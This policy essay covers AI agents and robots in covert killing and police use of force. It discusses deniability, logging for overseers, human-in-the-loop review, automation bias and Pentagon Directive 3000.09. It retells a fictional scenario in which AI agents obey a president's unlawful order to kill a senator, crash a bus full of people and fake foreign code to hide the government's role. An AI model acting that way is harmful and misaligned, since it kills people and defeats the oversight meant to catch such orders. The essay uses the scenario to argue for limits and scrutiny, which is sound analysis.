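A president who does not know what an AI agent is doing cannot stop it from doing something disastrous, but some leaders would accept that risk to preserve deniability. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and could not establish whether presidents had authorised them. Officials had spoken in hints and euphemisms, partly to protect the president. An AI agent that turned a vague wish into a detailed plan would make this kind of evasion easier.

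### Testing the argument on Cyber SEAL Team Six

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing an election to Senator Stephens, but polls suggest she would do much better against his running mate. The armed forces use AI advisers that can send the president's orders directly down the chain of command, in case she cannot reach the defence secretary in a crisis. Palmer secretly uses one of these advisers to order Cyber SEAL Team Six, a group of AI agents that carries out sensitive cyber operations, to kill Stephens.

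The agents study Stephens's travel plans and find that he will cross a high bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. To hide the American government's role, they route their messages through anonymous relays and copy the coding style of known foreign hackers.

The killing Palmer orders is murder, the U.S. Code forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, and no finding could authorise it. But these rules do not stop Palmer, because she does not write a finding. The requirement for a finding works mainly because officials refuse to act without one, partly to protect themselves from prosecution. AI agents with no fear of prosecution and no built-in limits would carry out the order anyway. *Law-Following AI* notes that lawyers disagree about whether a president would be immune for giving such an order.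 A president who believed she was immune might take the chance, even if the courts later ruled against her.

The story's strongest support for the argument about deniability is how few people know about the order. More than 20 people reportedly helped prepare the Fakhrizadeh killing, while Palmer may be the only human who knows about her order. If she keeps quiet, nobody can confess or testify against her. The fake foreign code could also lead the United States to blame another country, and perhaps retaliate against it.

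However, the story makes concealment look easier than it might be. It mentions no engineer who maintains the agents, no security team that notices the traffic, and no record of Palmer's conversation with her adviser. The sudden death of a presidential candidate would lead to an enormous investigation, and foreign intelligence services might have evidence of their own. The machines in the story also have no built-in limits. With such limits, the AI adviser could have refused to pass on the order, and a lockout could have stopped remote commands from steering the bus through a barrier. Palmer would then have had to find people to remove the limits, and they would have become witnesses.

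### Fewer agents at risk and possibly fewer bystanders

Governments have legitimate reasons to prefer robots for covert work. According to ProPublica, Israel killed at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, using operatives on motorcycles who attached bombs to cars in traffic or shot their targets at close range. In the remote-gun attack on Fakhrizadeh, the whole squad left Iran before the shooting began, according to the Times. Agents still faced danger during the eight months it took to smuggle in the parts, assemble the gun and watch him, so the robot removed the risk to them only in the last stage.

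Lower risk can also make a killing easier to approve, whether or not it is lawful, because a leader who can send a machine has one less reason to hold back. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Mossad called off an earlier operation against Fakhrizadeh because of practical difficulties. Barnea feared losing people and thought a plan to send commandos into an Iranian nuclear site was far too dangerous.

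Using the gun may also have spared Fakhrizadeh's wife, who was travelling with him. Israeli sources told The Jerusalem Post that the planners chose it because they expected it to hit only him. Fadavi said she was 25 centimetres away and unhurt, though he also said four bullets hit the head of Fakhrizadeh's security team. A bomb on the car would probably have put her in more danger, but a skilled gunman at the scene might also have spared her. One operation cannot show that remote weapons are generally more precise, especially when most of the evidence comes from the two governments involved.

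### Who could read the logs

Congress could require every robot used in a covert operation to carry an independent recorder that logs its orders, who gave them, what its sensors detected and when it fired. This would give investigators evidence that human agents rarely produce, since they avoid writing things down. But the log would be hard to reconcile with deniability, because a foreign government that stole it could also use it to prove what happened.

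The intelligence committees have a strong claim to read such logs. The U.S. Code requires agencies to give them any material about covert actions that they request for their work, including the legal basis for an operation. PolicyRisk notes that nobody may refuse on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. But the duty allows for the protection of exceptionally sensitive intelligence sources and methods, so an agency can delay or dispute a request. The committees also can't obtain records an agency hasn't kept, or ask about an operation they don't know exists.

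Overseers with a right to read an agency's documents may still be unable to scrutinize it independently. While Senate staff were investigating the CIA's secret prisons, the agency supplied documents on a computer network that it ran. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff. An agency that stored a robot's logs on its own computers could control what overseers saw and watch what they were looking for.

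Cryptography could reduce this problem without making the logs public. After each order, the robot could compute a short code, called a hash, from the log and send it to the inspector general and the committees. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if someone later changed the log. A hash cannot restore a deleted log, so an outside body would also need an encrypted copy. To stop any one official from leaking or suppressing that copy, the system could split the decryption key between the agency, the inspector general and a judge, so that opening the file would take any two of them.

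This arrangement would still depend on people who are able and willing to examine the file. In the story of Cyber SEAL Team Six, Palmer could dismiss the inspector general and order the agency to refuse, leaving the judge with only one of the two parts of the key needed to open it. Letting a judge and a committee open the file together would remove the president's control over it. It would also give members of the opposition access to some of the government's most sensitive secrets, so presidents of either party would probably resist it.

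## Police use of force by robot

A police force that kills someone usually cannot deny it, and a prosecutor or a court can ask whether the killing was lawful. The rules they apply assume that an officer who uses force is close enough to the suspect to be in danger. An officer who uses a robot may be in no danger. The officer's safety could make a killing harder to justify, but it could also give the officer time to avoid one.

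### When police may use force

Under the United Nations principles on police force, officers must try non-violent means first and may use force only if those means fail or have no prospect of working. The force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to what the officers are trying to achieve. Officers may shoot at people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must warn people before shooting, unless a warning would be pointless or would put someone at risk.

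In *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021), Christian Enemark follows the former UN investigator Christof Heyns in splitting necessity into three questions: whether a less harmful method would work, whether less force would be enough, and whether police have to act within seconds or could wait for hours.

Nobody can answer these questions in advance for a whole class of people. Suppose a man is holding a knife in a car park. Whether force is necessary depends on whether he is listening to the officer talking to him. Whether a bullet is proportionate depends on whom he could hurt and who is standing behind him. The threat is imminent if he is running at someone, but probably not if he is sitting on a kerb 20 metres from anyone. A stun gun might be a workable alternative unless he is wearing a thick coat. All these answers change if he drops the knife. UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and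 crime, gives the example of a gunman holding a hostage. An officer may shoot to kill only if the officer honestly believes the gunman is about to pull the trigger.

Soldiers at war work under looser rules. They may kill enemy fighters without warning for belonging to the other side, unless those fighters have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They may also accept some danger to civilians. A Geneva Academy study of autonomous weapons contrasts this "categorical killing" with the duty under human rights law to "individuate" force, or justify it against each particular person. Correctly identifying the target therefore does much to justify a shooting by a soldier but very little to justify one by a police officer.

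American law gives officers more latitude to use force than the UN principles do. The Constitution requires force to be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) notes that courts give considerable weight to officers' statements that they feared for their lives, even when that fear proves mistaken.

The most recent major ruling, the Supreme Court of the United States' *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), shows that the lawfulness of force can depend heavily on the danger to the officer. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he began shooting. He fired twice and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and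 ruled for him. The justices unanimously rejected this approach and told courts to consider everything relevant that happened beforehand. They did not decide whether an officer's role in creating the danger should count against him. The answer will matter for robots, because a court might ask why an officer had to be in danger at all if the police could have sent a robot.

Lawyers could also argue about what "on the scene" means when the officer is somewhere else. Enemark points out that, read strictly, the standard would not cover an officer who uses force from a distance. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, says it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot or a gun. Judges would probably find the ACLU's view easier to apply, and would ask what a reasonable officer would have concluded from the robot's video.

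### Dallas, July 2016

At about 9 p.m. on 7 July 2016, near the end of a protest in Dallas against police killings of black men, an Army reservist named Micah Johnson opened fire on police, killing five officers. SWAT officers trapped him behind a corner at the end of a hallway on the second floor of a community college.

Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson from about 30 feet away. Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, published ten years later, reports that they talked for four hours, but the police chief, David Brown, said at the time that it was two. Gordon offered to let Johnson explain himself to television crews. Johnson replied that he had said enough with his rifle and that the talking was over.

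According to Jamie Thompson's *Standoff* (2020), Jeremy Borchardt, a SWAT officer who specialised in explosives, came up with the idea of using a robot. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first rejected the pound of explosive Borchardt wanted. Hertel feared that the shock wave would injure officers, and that they might have to pull back so far that Johnson could escape. Borchardt replied that the department's rules let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, and that any officer they sent down the hallway would die. Hertel changed his mind and told the team to start building the device while they waited for commanders to decide.

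Brown made the final decision. He had asked for a creative plan that would keep officers out of the line of fire, and CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that the team improvised one in 15 to 20 minutes. Brown asked how much explosive they would use and told them not to bring the building down. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said he gave no other guidance. Gordon kept Johnson talking while other officers drove the robot to the other side of the wall from him, and the explosion killed Johnson. A specific warning would have defeated the plan, and the UN principles let police omit one when it would put people at risk.

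Jamie Thompson describes several other options the officers considered. The Dallas Observer's *Chief Brown, on CNN, Describes Choice to Use Robot to End Standoff* reports a CNN interview in which Brown explained why he ruled out a sniper.

| Option | Why police rejected it |
|---|---|
| Tear gas | Many officers had no gas masks, Johnson might have had one, and he might have come out shooting |
| Heavy rifles fired through the wall | Officers did not know exactly where he was, and other people might have been in the building |
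| A sniper | Getting a shot would have exposed more officers to his fire |
| Explosives to bring down the ceiling or floor | The concrete and steel would have needed a huge bomb |
| A robot carrying a shotgun | The robot was slow, and Johnson could have disabled it before it fired |

Waiting is the hardest option to assess. Police had Johnson at least partly contained by about ten o'clock, and a barricaded man eventually gets tired. But his bullets could pass through the thin walls, and investigators later collected 118 shell casings from the hallway. Police were not sure the building was empty, and two students were hiding there. Gordon thought Johnson might charge at the officers and kill more of them. The killing is easy to defend under the American standard, because Johnson had already killed five people and was promising to kill more. Under the stricter UN standard, whether it was justified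 depends on whether officers could have kept him trapped for the rest of the night without him killing anyone else, and no published account establishes whether they could have.

In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The grand jury did not rule that the killing was lawful, because a grand jury only decides whether to bring charges. It hears prosecutors' evidence in private and does not publish its reasons. While the investigation was open, officials refused journalists' requests for the autopsies and the transcripts of the negotiations.

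It was still clear who was responsible, because officers steered the robot throughout and Brown said publicly that he had approved the plan and would do the same again. Several people had a chance to object beforehand. Hertel did, but he was worried about other officers, not about whether police should kill Johnson this way.

### The self-defence argument

Peter Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force on people. He has also argued that armed police robots lack the usual excuse for killing. In *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, which Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excerpts, he observes that officers who kill almost always say they were defending themselves, but "a robot has no right to self-defense". The argument can be set out in four steps:

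1. Police may kill only to stop a grave threat to someone.
2. When police kill, the person they say was under threat is usually an officer.
3. If police send a robot instead, no officer is in danger, and the robot has no life to lose.
4. Lethal force by robot is therefore justified only when someone else is in danger, which rules out most of the cases in which officers now kill.

The first premise is consistent with the UN principles and with American law, which lets police shoot fleeing suspects only if they are dangerous. The second premise is about how often officers plead self-defence. If Asaro overestimates this, the argument covers fewer cases, but it still applies whenever an officer's life would have been the only one at risk.

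The third premise is more open to dispute. Joh reasons that if the law treats robots as property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people, because the law values life over property. A man who attacks a patrol robot with a baseball bat commits a crime, but the operator could not kill him to save the machine. She leaves the question open because courts might one day give robots a status between property and people. She suggests that a robot might be allowed to use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid destruction, perhaps with a human's approval.

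A better objection to the third premise is that officers are often nearby even when a robot goes in first. In Dallas they were in the same hallway, behind walls that a rifle bullet could pierce. They could not leave, because Johnson might have escaped and killed someone else. The self-defence argument therefore does not show that the Dallas killing was wrong.

The argument matters more when police could safely stay back. Suppose a man is alone in his house with a gun and is threatening nobody outside. Police do not have to send anyone in, so the danger to an officer who entered would not justify killing the man with a robot. If it did, police could justify using a robot against almost any armed person who refused to come out.

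A robot also gives police more chances to try alternatives to lethal force. Because they can risk losing it, they can send it close enough to talk to a suspect, see what he is doing or take his weapon. Isaacs and colleagues note that in 2016, the year of the Dallas killing, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded suspect. Where a rule requires police to try lesser means first, these options make it harder for them to argue that a killing by robot was unavoidable.

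### Hostages and bystanders

The self-defence argument is much weaker when a suspect is threatening someone else. *Policebots Revisited* (2025), an essay on a philosopher's blog, generally favours using robots to capture people alive but accepts an exception for a hostage-taker who would probably kill hostages while the robot tried to subdue him.

The exception depends on who could be harmed if a less lethal method fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's stun gun would stop a gunman 70% of the time and a bullet would stop him 95% of the time. If he is alone, police should try the stun gun, because the 30% chance of failure puts only a robot at risk. If he is about to shoot a hostage, the same failure could lead to an innocent person's death, and the bullet may be the only method that counts as effective. The robot's own safety should not affect either decision.

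The cases that best justify killing a suspect can also be those in which police most need to be present, so a robot is not always the right weapon even when other people are in danger. Enemark thinks an armed drone would probably be justified against a lone sniper firing into a crowd from a tall building, with nobody near him. A gunman surrounded by hostages is a harder case, because the drone might hit the hostages. An officer on the scene can negotiate more easily and accept a surrender at once. An officer could also watch a suspected suicide bomber's behaviour closely and get within point-blank range less conspicuously than a drone could.

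Asaro also worries that using robots in rare emergencies will lead to routine use. He notes that American police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them mainly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. This shows that a police force can reserve a tactic for emergencies in its training manual and still use it mostly for something else, though it does not show that robots would follow the same path.

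### Whether less-lethal robots would reduce shootings

Less-lethal weapons, such as stun guns, pepper spray and rubber bullets, usually stop people without killing them. Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which American police used Tasers, the best-known stun guns, and that some of those who died had unknown physical vulnerabilities.

Several companies have tried to put these weapons on drones. In 2014, the South African firm Desert Wolf began selling the Skunk, a drone with four barrels that can fire pepper balls into a crowd. Police in the Indian city of Lucknow reportedly bought five the next year. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a stun-gun drone for stopping mass shootings in 2022 and then paused the work.

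Supporters argue that distance gives officers time. An officer facing a man who may have a gun cannot easily risk using a stun gun that might fail, but a robot's operator can. The operator can also wait to see what someone is reaching for, whereas police have sometimes shot people reaching for a phone because an officer who waited could have been killed. In the Barnes case, a drone could have followed the car, so nobody would have had to cling to its side. Yana Welinder, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, likewise suggests that robots could make some threats less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force.

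The UN principles recommend shields and helmets for the same reason, to reduce officers' need for weapons. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used force far less often after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. This is encouraging evidence that safer officers use less force. But it may not apply to drone operators, because an officer behind a shield is still face to face with the crowd and a drone operator may be miles away.

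Opponents argue that police use force more often when it is easy. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, describes the fear that officers will use force more readily on someone they see on a screen than on someone in front of them. The ACLU compares the possible uses of armed robots to a pyramid, with emergencies like Dallas at the tip and a much larger number of less serious situations below. If a robot with pepper spray is already hovering over a man who refuses to leave a shop, spraying him may be quicker than continuing to talk to him.

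A flying robot also lacks the mildest kinds of force. When officers use force, they most often push people, hold their arms or handcuff them, Enemark notes, and a drone can do none of these. After a spoken warning, its next option is a weapon that works at a distance. It might give an electric shock to a man whom an officer would have led away by the elbow. Ground robots with arms could fill part of this gap, but only if they could hold a struggling person without breaking bones.

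Both sides could be right, since robots might lead police to shoot fewer people but shock or spray more. Comparing only shootings before and after police adopt robots would therefore be misleading. A fair study would count every use of force and estimate how many of the people subjected to it would have faced none if an officer had come instead.

No study has shown which effect is larger. When the Policing Project drew up its proposed rules, American police had killed only one person with a robot, and one case cannot show a trend. Even for ordinary police drones, *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* found no systematic, independently validated evaluations of whether they work. The pepper-spray drones now going into American schools may provide some data, but not about ordinary policing.

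The closest research is about how officers experience distance. *'Drones for good'*, an interview study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that its members felt far from "real" operations and from their core purpose, to serve and protect, but remained strongly committed to police values. The study did not measure how often anyone used force. Milgram's results on distance support the opponents, but his participants were never in danger, so the results cannot show how officers would behave once they no longer feared being shot.

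Because of this uncertainty, the Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robot force, including less-lethal force, while a task force studies it. But a moratorium would also stop real-world evidence from building up. Researchers could partly make up for this by using simulators to give officers the same staged incidents in person and through a robot's camera, then comparing what they do.

### Fear, bias and the decision not to shoot

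Fear and bias both distort officers' judgement, and distance helps more with fear than with bias. The Society Pages describes an experiment, *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, in which participants saw photographs of black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet. They had to decide quickly whether to "shoot", and were more likely to shoot an unarmed man by mistake if he was black. In later work by the same researchers, trained police officers also reacted faster when the picture matched the stereotype, but their decisions to shoot were much less biased.

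A remote operator who has time to look again should mistake fewer wallets for guns. But operators can still be prejudiced, and may have to hurry when a suspect threatens someone else. A camera above a man's head may also fail to show that he is confused, drunk or deaf, which an officer at the scene can notice.

Software would not necessarily be fairer than human officers. Joh warns that if programs send patrol robots to places with many past arrests, they will concentrate on the neighbourhoods that police already watch most closely. Officers ignore many minor offences, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they favour certain people. A robot that enforced every rule would remove the favouritism, but residents of a heavily patrolled district might feel they were living under occupation.

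Discretion matters most when the law permits force but does not require it. An officer may be legally allowed to shoot a man who is walking towards her with a knife, but decide to step back and keep talking. A robot programmed to use force whenever the law allowed it would make the legal maximum the normal response. *Robocops* (2016), from the British think tank the Police Foundation, argues that this kind of moral judgement makes much of police work unsuitable for automation, and adds that the public wants officers to take responsibility for their judgements.

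Programming a robot to judge when to use force would be very difficult. Asaro calls this the "deadly design problem". Designers might be able to make a robot recognise raised hands as surrender, he writes, but many of the legal rules on force depend on subtler signs. A man might raise only one hand because the other is injured, or reach for his waistband because an officer has just told him to show his identity card.

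An officer's discretion affects more people when police face a crowd. Under the UN principles, police should avoid force when they break up an unlawful but peaceful assembly, or use as little as they can. Officers facing people sitting on courthouse steps can see that they are peaceful, and some may hold back because they recognise a neighbour. The principles also protect any officer who refuses an order to use force that would breach the principles. A drone operator has the same right to refuse but sees the crowd from above, where one person throwing a bottle may be easier to notice than a hundred sitting still. Enemark adds that tear gas can make a crowd panic and stampede, however police deliver it. Officers on the ground might see that the exits were blocked and decide not to use the gas, while a drone without built-in limits would release it as soon as its operator gave the command.

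## Keeping a human in the loop

A robot has a human in the loop if it cannot use force until a person approves that particular use. This is one way to keep human judgement between an order and the robot's weapon. For example, an approver could notice that a crowd on courthouse steps is peaceful and decide not to release gas. But approvers often have to decide quickly, using information that the robot supplies, and sometimes they are the people who wanted to use force.

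### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a police drone with a stun gun is watching a man in a car park. With a human in the loop, the drone can track him and recommend a shot, but it cannot fire until its operator approves. With a human on the loop, the drone fires by itself unless the operator stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, the drone chooses whom to shoot and fires without supervision.

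The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories that the US Defense Department uses for weapons.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine holds its fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | The machine fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | The machine fires | Autonomous |

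The Pentagon's standard for keeping a human in the loop is looser than the one police would need. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", so one decision can cover several targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Police have to justify force against each person, so permission to spray "the group on the steps" would not be enough even if nobody had moved.

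The same weapon can also change category. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. If only procedure requires that decision, a commander can remove the requirement with an order. The requirement becomes a built-in limit if the software keeps the weapon locked until someone approves the attack and the people using the drone cannot switch the lock off.

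### What makes approval a real check

If a drone's software reports that a man in a car park is holding a gun and recommends firing, the operator's approval is worth little unless the operator can independently check whether the software is wrong. A red box around the man's hand labelled "gun" only repeats the software's conclusion. The unprocessed video might show that he is holding a phone, or an officer nearby might know that he works there and is carrying a drill.

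The operator also needs time to look and the competence to judge. Competence means knowing the law on force and how the software tends to fail, for example that it often mistakes dark tools for guns at dusk. An operator watching six drones may have no time to check the video and may not remember what the man in it was doing a minute ago.

An operator's refusal must also be binding. It isn't if the software passes the request to one colleague after another until somebody accepts, or treats ten seconds of silence as approval. Operators must also be able to refuse without being penalized. Under the United Nations principles, governments should protect officers who refuse to use unlawful force, but an officer who rejects many recommendations might still be denied promotion. If supervisors question every rejection but no approvals, operators will soon learn to approve.

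### Automation bias

Even an operator with time and good information may accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used simulated drone strikes to study how people respond to a robot's advice. Participants saw a rapid series of target photographs, each marked as an ally or an enemy. They then saw one of the photographs again without its mark, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell. The participants were not trained operators and the task was deliberately hard, so some of them may reasonably have trusted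 the robot over their own memory.

Trained professionals make the same mistake on tasks they know well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

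| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Officers would come to trust police software in the same way if it usually identified guns correctly.

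Teaching people about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%.

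When people follow bad advice from a machine, time pressure seems to affect how serious their errors are more than how often they make them. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases bad advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. Hiding the machine's suggestions may not be the remedy, because people may do worse without them.

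The design of the approval screen can also affect an operator's decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A police system would probably have the same effect if operators could approve with one tap but had to explain every rejection in writing. Investigators would want the explanation, so the system could also require one after an approval, or let operators write it once the incident is over.

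None of these people was a police officer deciding whether a robot should hurt someone. An officer who expects to be held responsible for a wrongful shooting might check more carefully than a volunteer, or might feel safer following the machine because he could blame the software for wrongly detecting a gun.

### What a weak reviewer is worth

Suppose police robots propose 100 uses of force, and five of them are wrongful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrongful ones lets two go ahead, while a reviewer who catches 20% lets four go ahead. These numbers are invented, but 20% is about the rate at which inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study reached the right answer despite a wrong suggestion.

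The police force might not notice the difference between the two reviewers, because if neither rejects any justified proposals, the better one approves 97 out of 100 and the worse one 99. The force could find out which reviewer it has by including staged proposals that it knows to be wrong, with the weapon disconnected. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

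Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to, because both reviewers would probably look at the same video with the same red box on it. Even if each caught 20% of wrongful proposals independently, an average of 3.2 out of five would go ahead, compared with four with one reviewer. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

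Weak review can cancel its benefit if it makes people more comfortable using the robot. Suppose police robots propose uses of force, and 5% of the proposals are wrongful. With no reviewer, 100 proposals would lead to five wrongful uses on average. If the police allow 125 proposals because a human checks each one, a reviewer who catches 20% of the wrongful ones would still let five through on average. With a reviewer who catches 60%, the number of proposals would have to reach 250 before the benefit disappeared.

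### A thousand attacks in a day

The largest recent example of AI-assisted targeting comes from the 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped the American military carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds.

One reviewer could not have examined every target properly, but several could have worked in parallel. If each review took ten minutes, seven people working at any one time could keep up, or 21 people in three eight-hour shifts. Hour-long reviews would take about 42 people at a time, which a large military could manage. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. The pace therefore does not prove that anyone skipped a review. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need to know how many people did them, how long they took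 and how often reviewers rejected a target, and those figures are not public.

More time would not necessarily have prevented the best-known mistake of the campaign. Early in the war, the United States struck an Iranian girls' school. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A reviewer who spent an hour checking the target against the same data would have found no mismatch, but a recent satellite image might have quickly revealed the error.

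Police will not approve 1,000 attacks in a day, but an operator could briefly face a faster pace. If one person supervised 12 drones at a riot and each drone proposed a use of force every two minutes, the operator would have ten seconds for each decision. More operators would help only if each could see enough of the riot to understand what was happening.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and said that the department's main policy on autonomous weapons maintains this. That policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has a weaker requirement. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet this requirement without manually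 controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where, how and why to use it and then letting it select its own targets.

American officials left the word "appropriate" vague on purpose, because they think the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. This flexibility is easiest to defend for a ship under missile attack, where a gun would fire too late if a sailor had to approve each shot. The targets are also missiles rather than people, so a mistake about one of them may kill nobody. The flexibility is much harder to defend for weapons aimed at people, and police rarely face anything like the missile attack.

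The directive relies more on senior officials than on operators. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that attack objects to defend bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

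Outsiders have had little chance to see whether the review works. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the last update, the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A written policy also doesn't guarantee that the Pentagon will follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not closely follow its own AI guidelines.

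The directive binds only organisations inside the Defense Department, which include the National Security Agency but not the CIA, ICE or any police force. It applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force, so a military drone that chose people to pepper-spray by itself would need senior approval. The directive would not apply to a police department that bought the same drone. It also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover Cyber SEAL Team Six, the fictional group of AI agents that hacks a senator's bus, even though the group belongs to the armed forces.

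This version may not last much longer. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the hurry and asked the Pentagon in a letter how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops by mistake.

By early December there was no public sign of the new text. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it, since the law requires it to tell only the defence committees of Congress, within 30 days. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the policy. Meanwhile, the department was pressing ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a new headquarters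 for drones and robots is due to begin operating by October 2027.

Congress is considering rules of its own. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would require a way for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging legislators to include such protections.

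Other proposals would widen the directive to cover software that helps plan attacks. The House version of the bill would extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that software that selects targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. This would close an important gap, because even if a person pulls every trigger, software may already have made the most important judgement by drawing up a target list that no one reviewed.

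### When the radio link fails

An operator cannot approve a robot's actions when the radio link fails, so designers have to decide in advance whether the robot will then stop or continue on its own.

Armies have a strong reason to let a drone continue its mission after it loses contact, because their enemies jam radio signals. Bondar and Mande write that most drones fall from the sky or drift off course when they lose contact. Some newer weapons can continue. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, that could lose the link and still pursue a target the operator had already selected. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

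Finishing an attack a person has approved is different from choosing a new target. The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing contact. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further instructions from its operator.

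Police would find it hard to justify letting a robot finish even an approved use of force after it loses contact with its operator. A man with a knife may drop it a second after the link fails, and the operator who approved the shot cannot withdraw the approval. The safest rule is that every approval lapses when contact is lost, and the robot locks its weapon and then lands, returns or waits.

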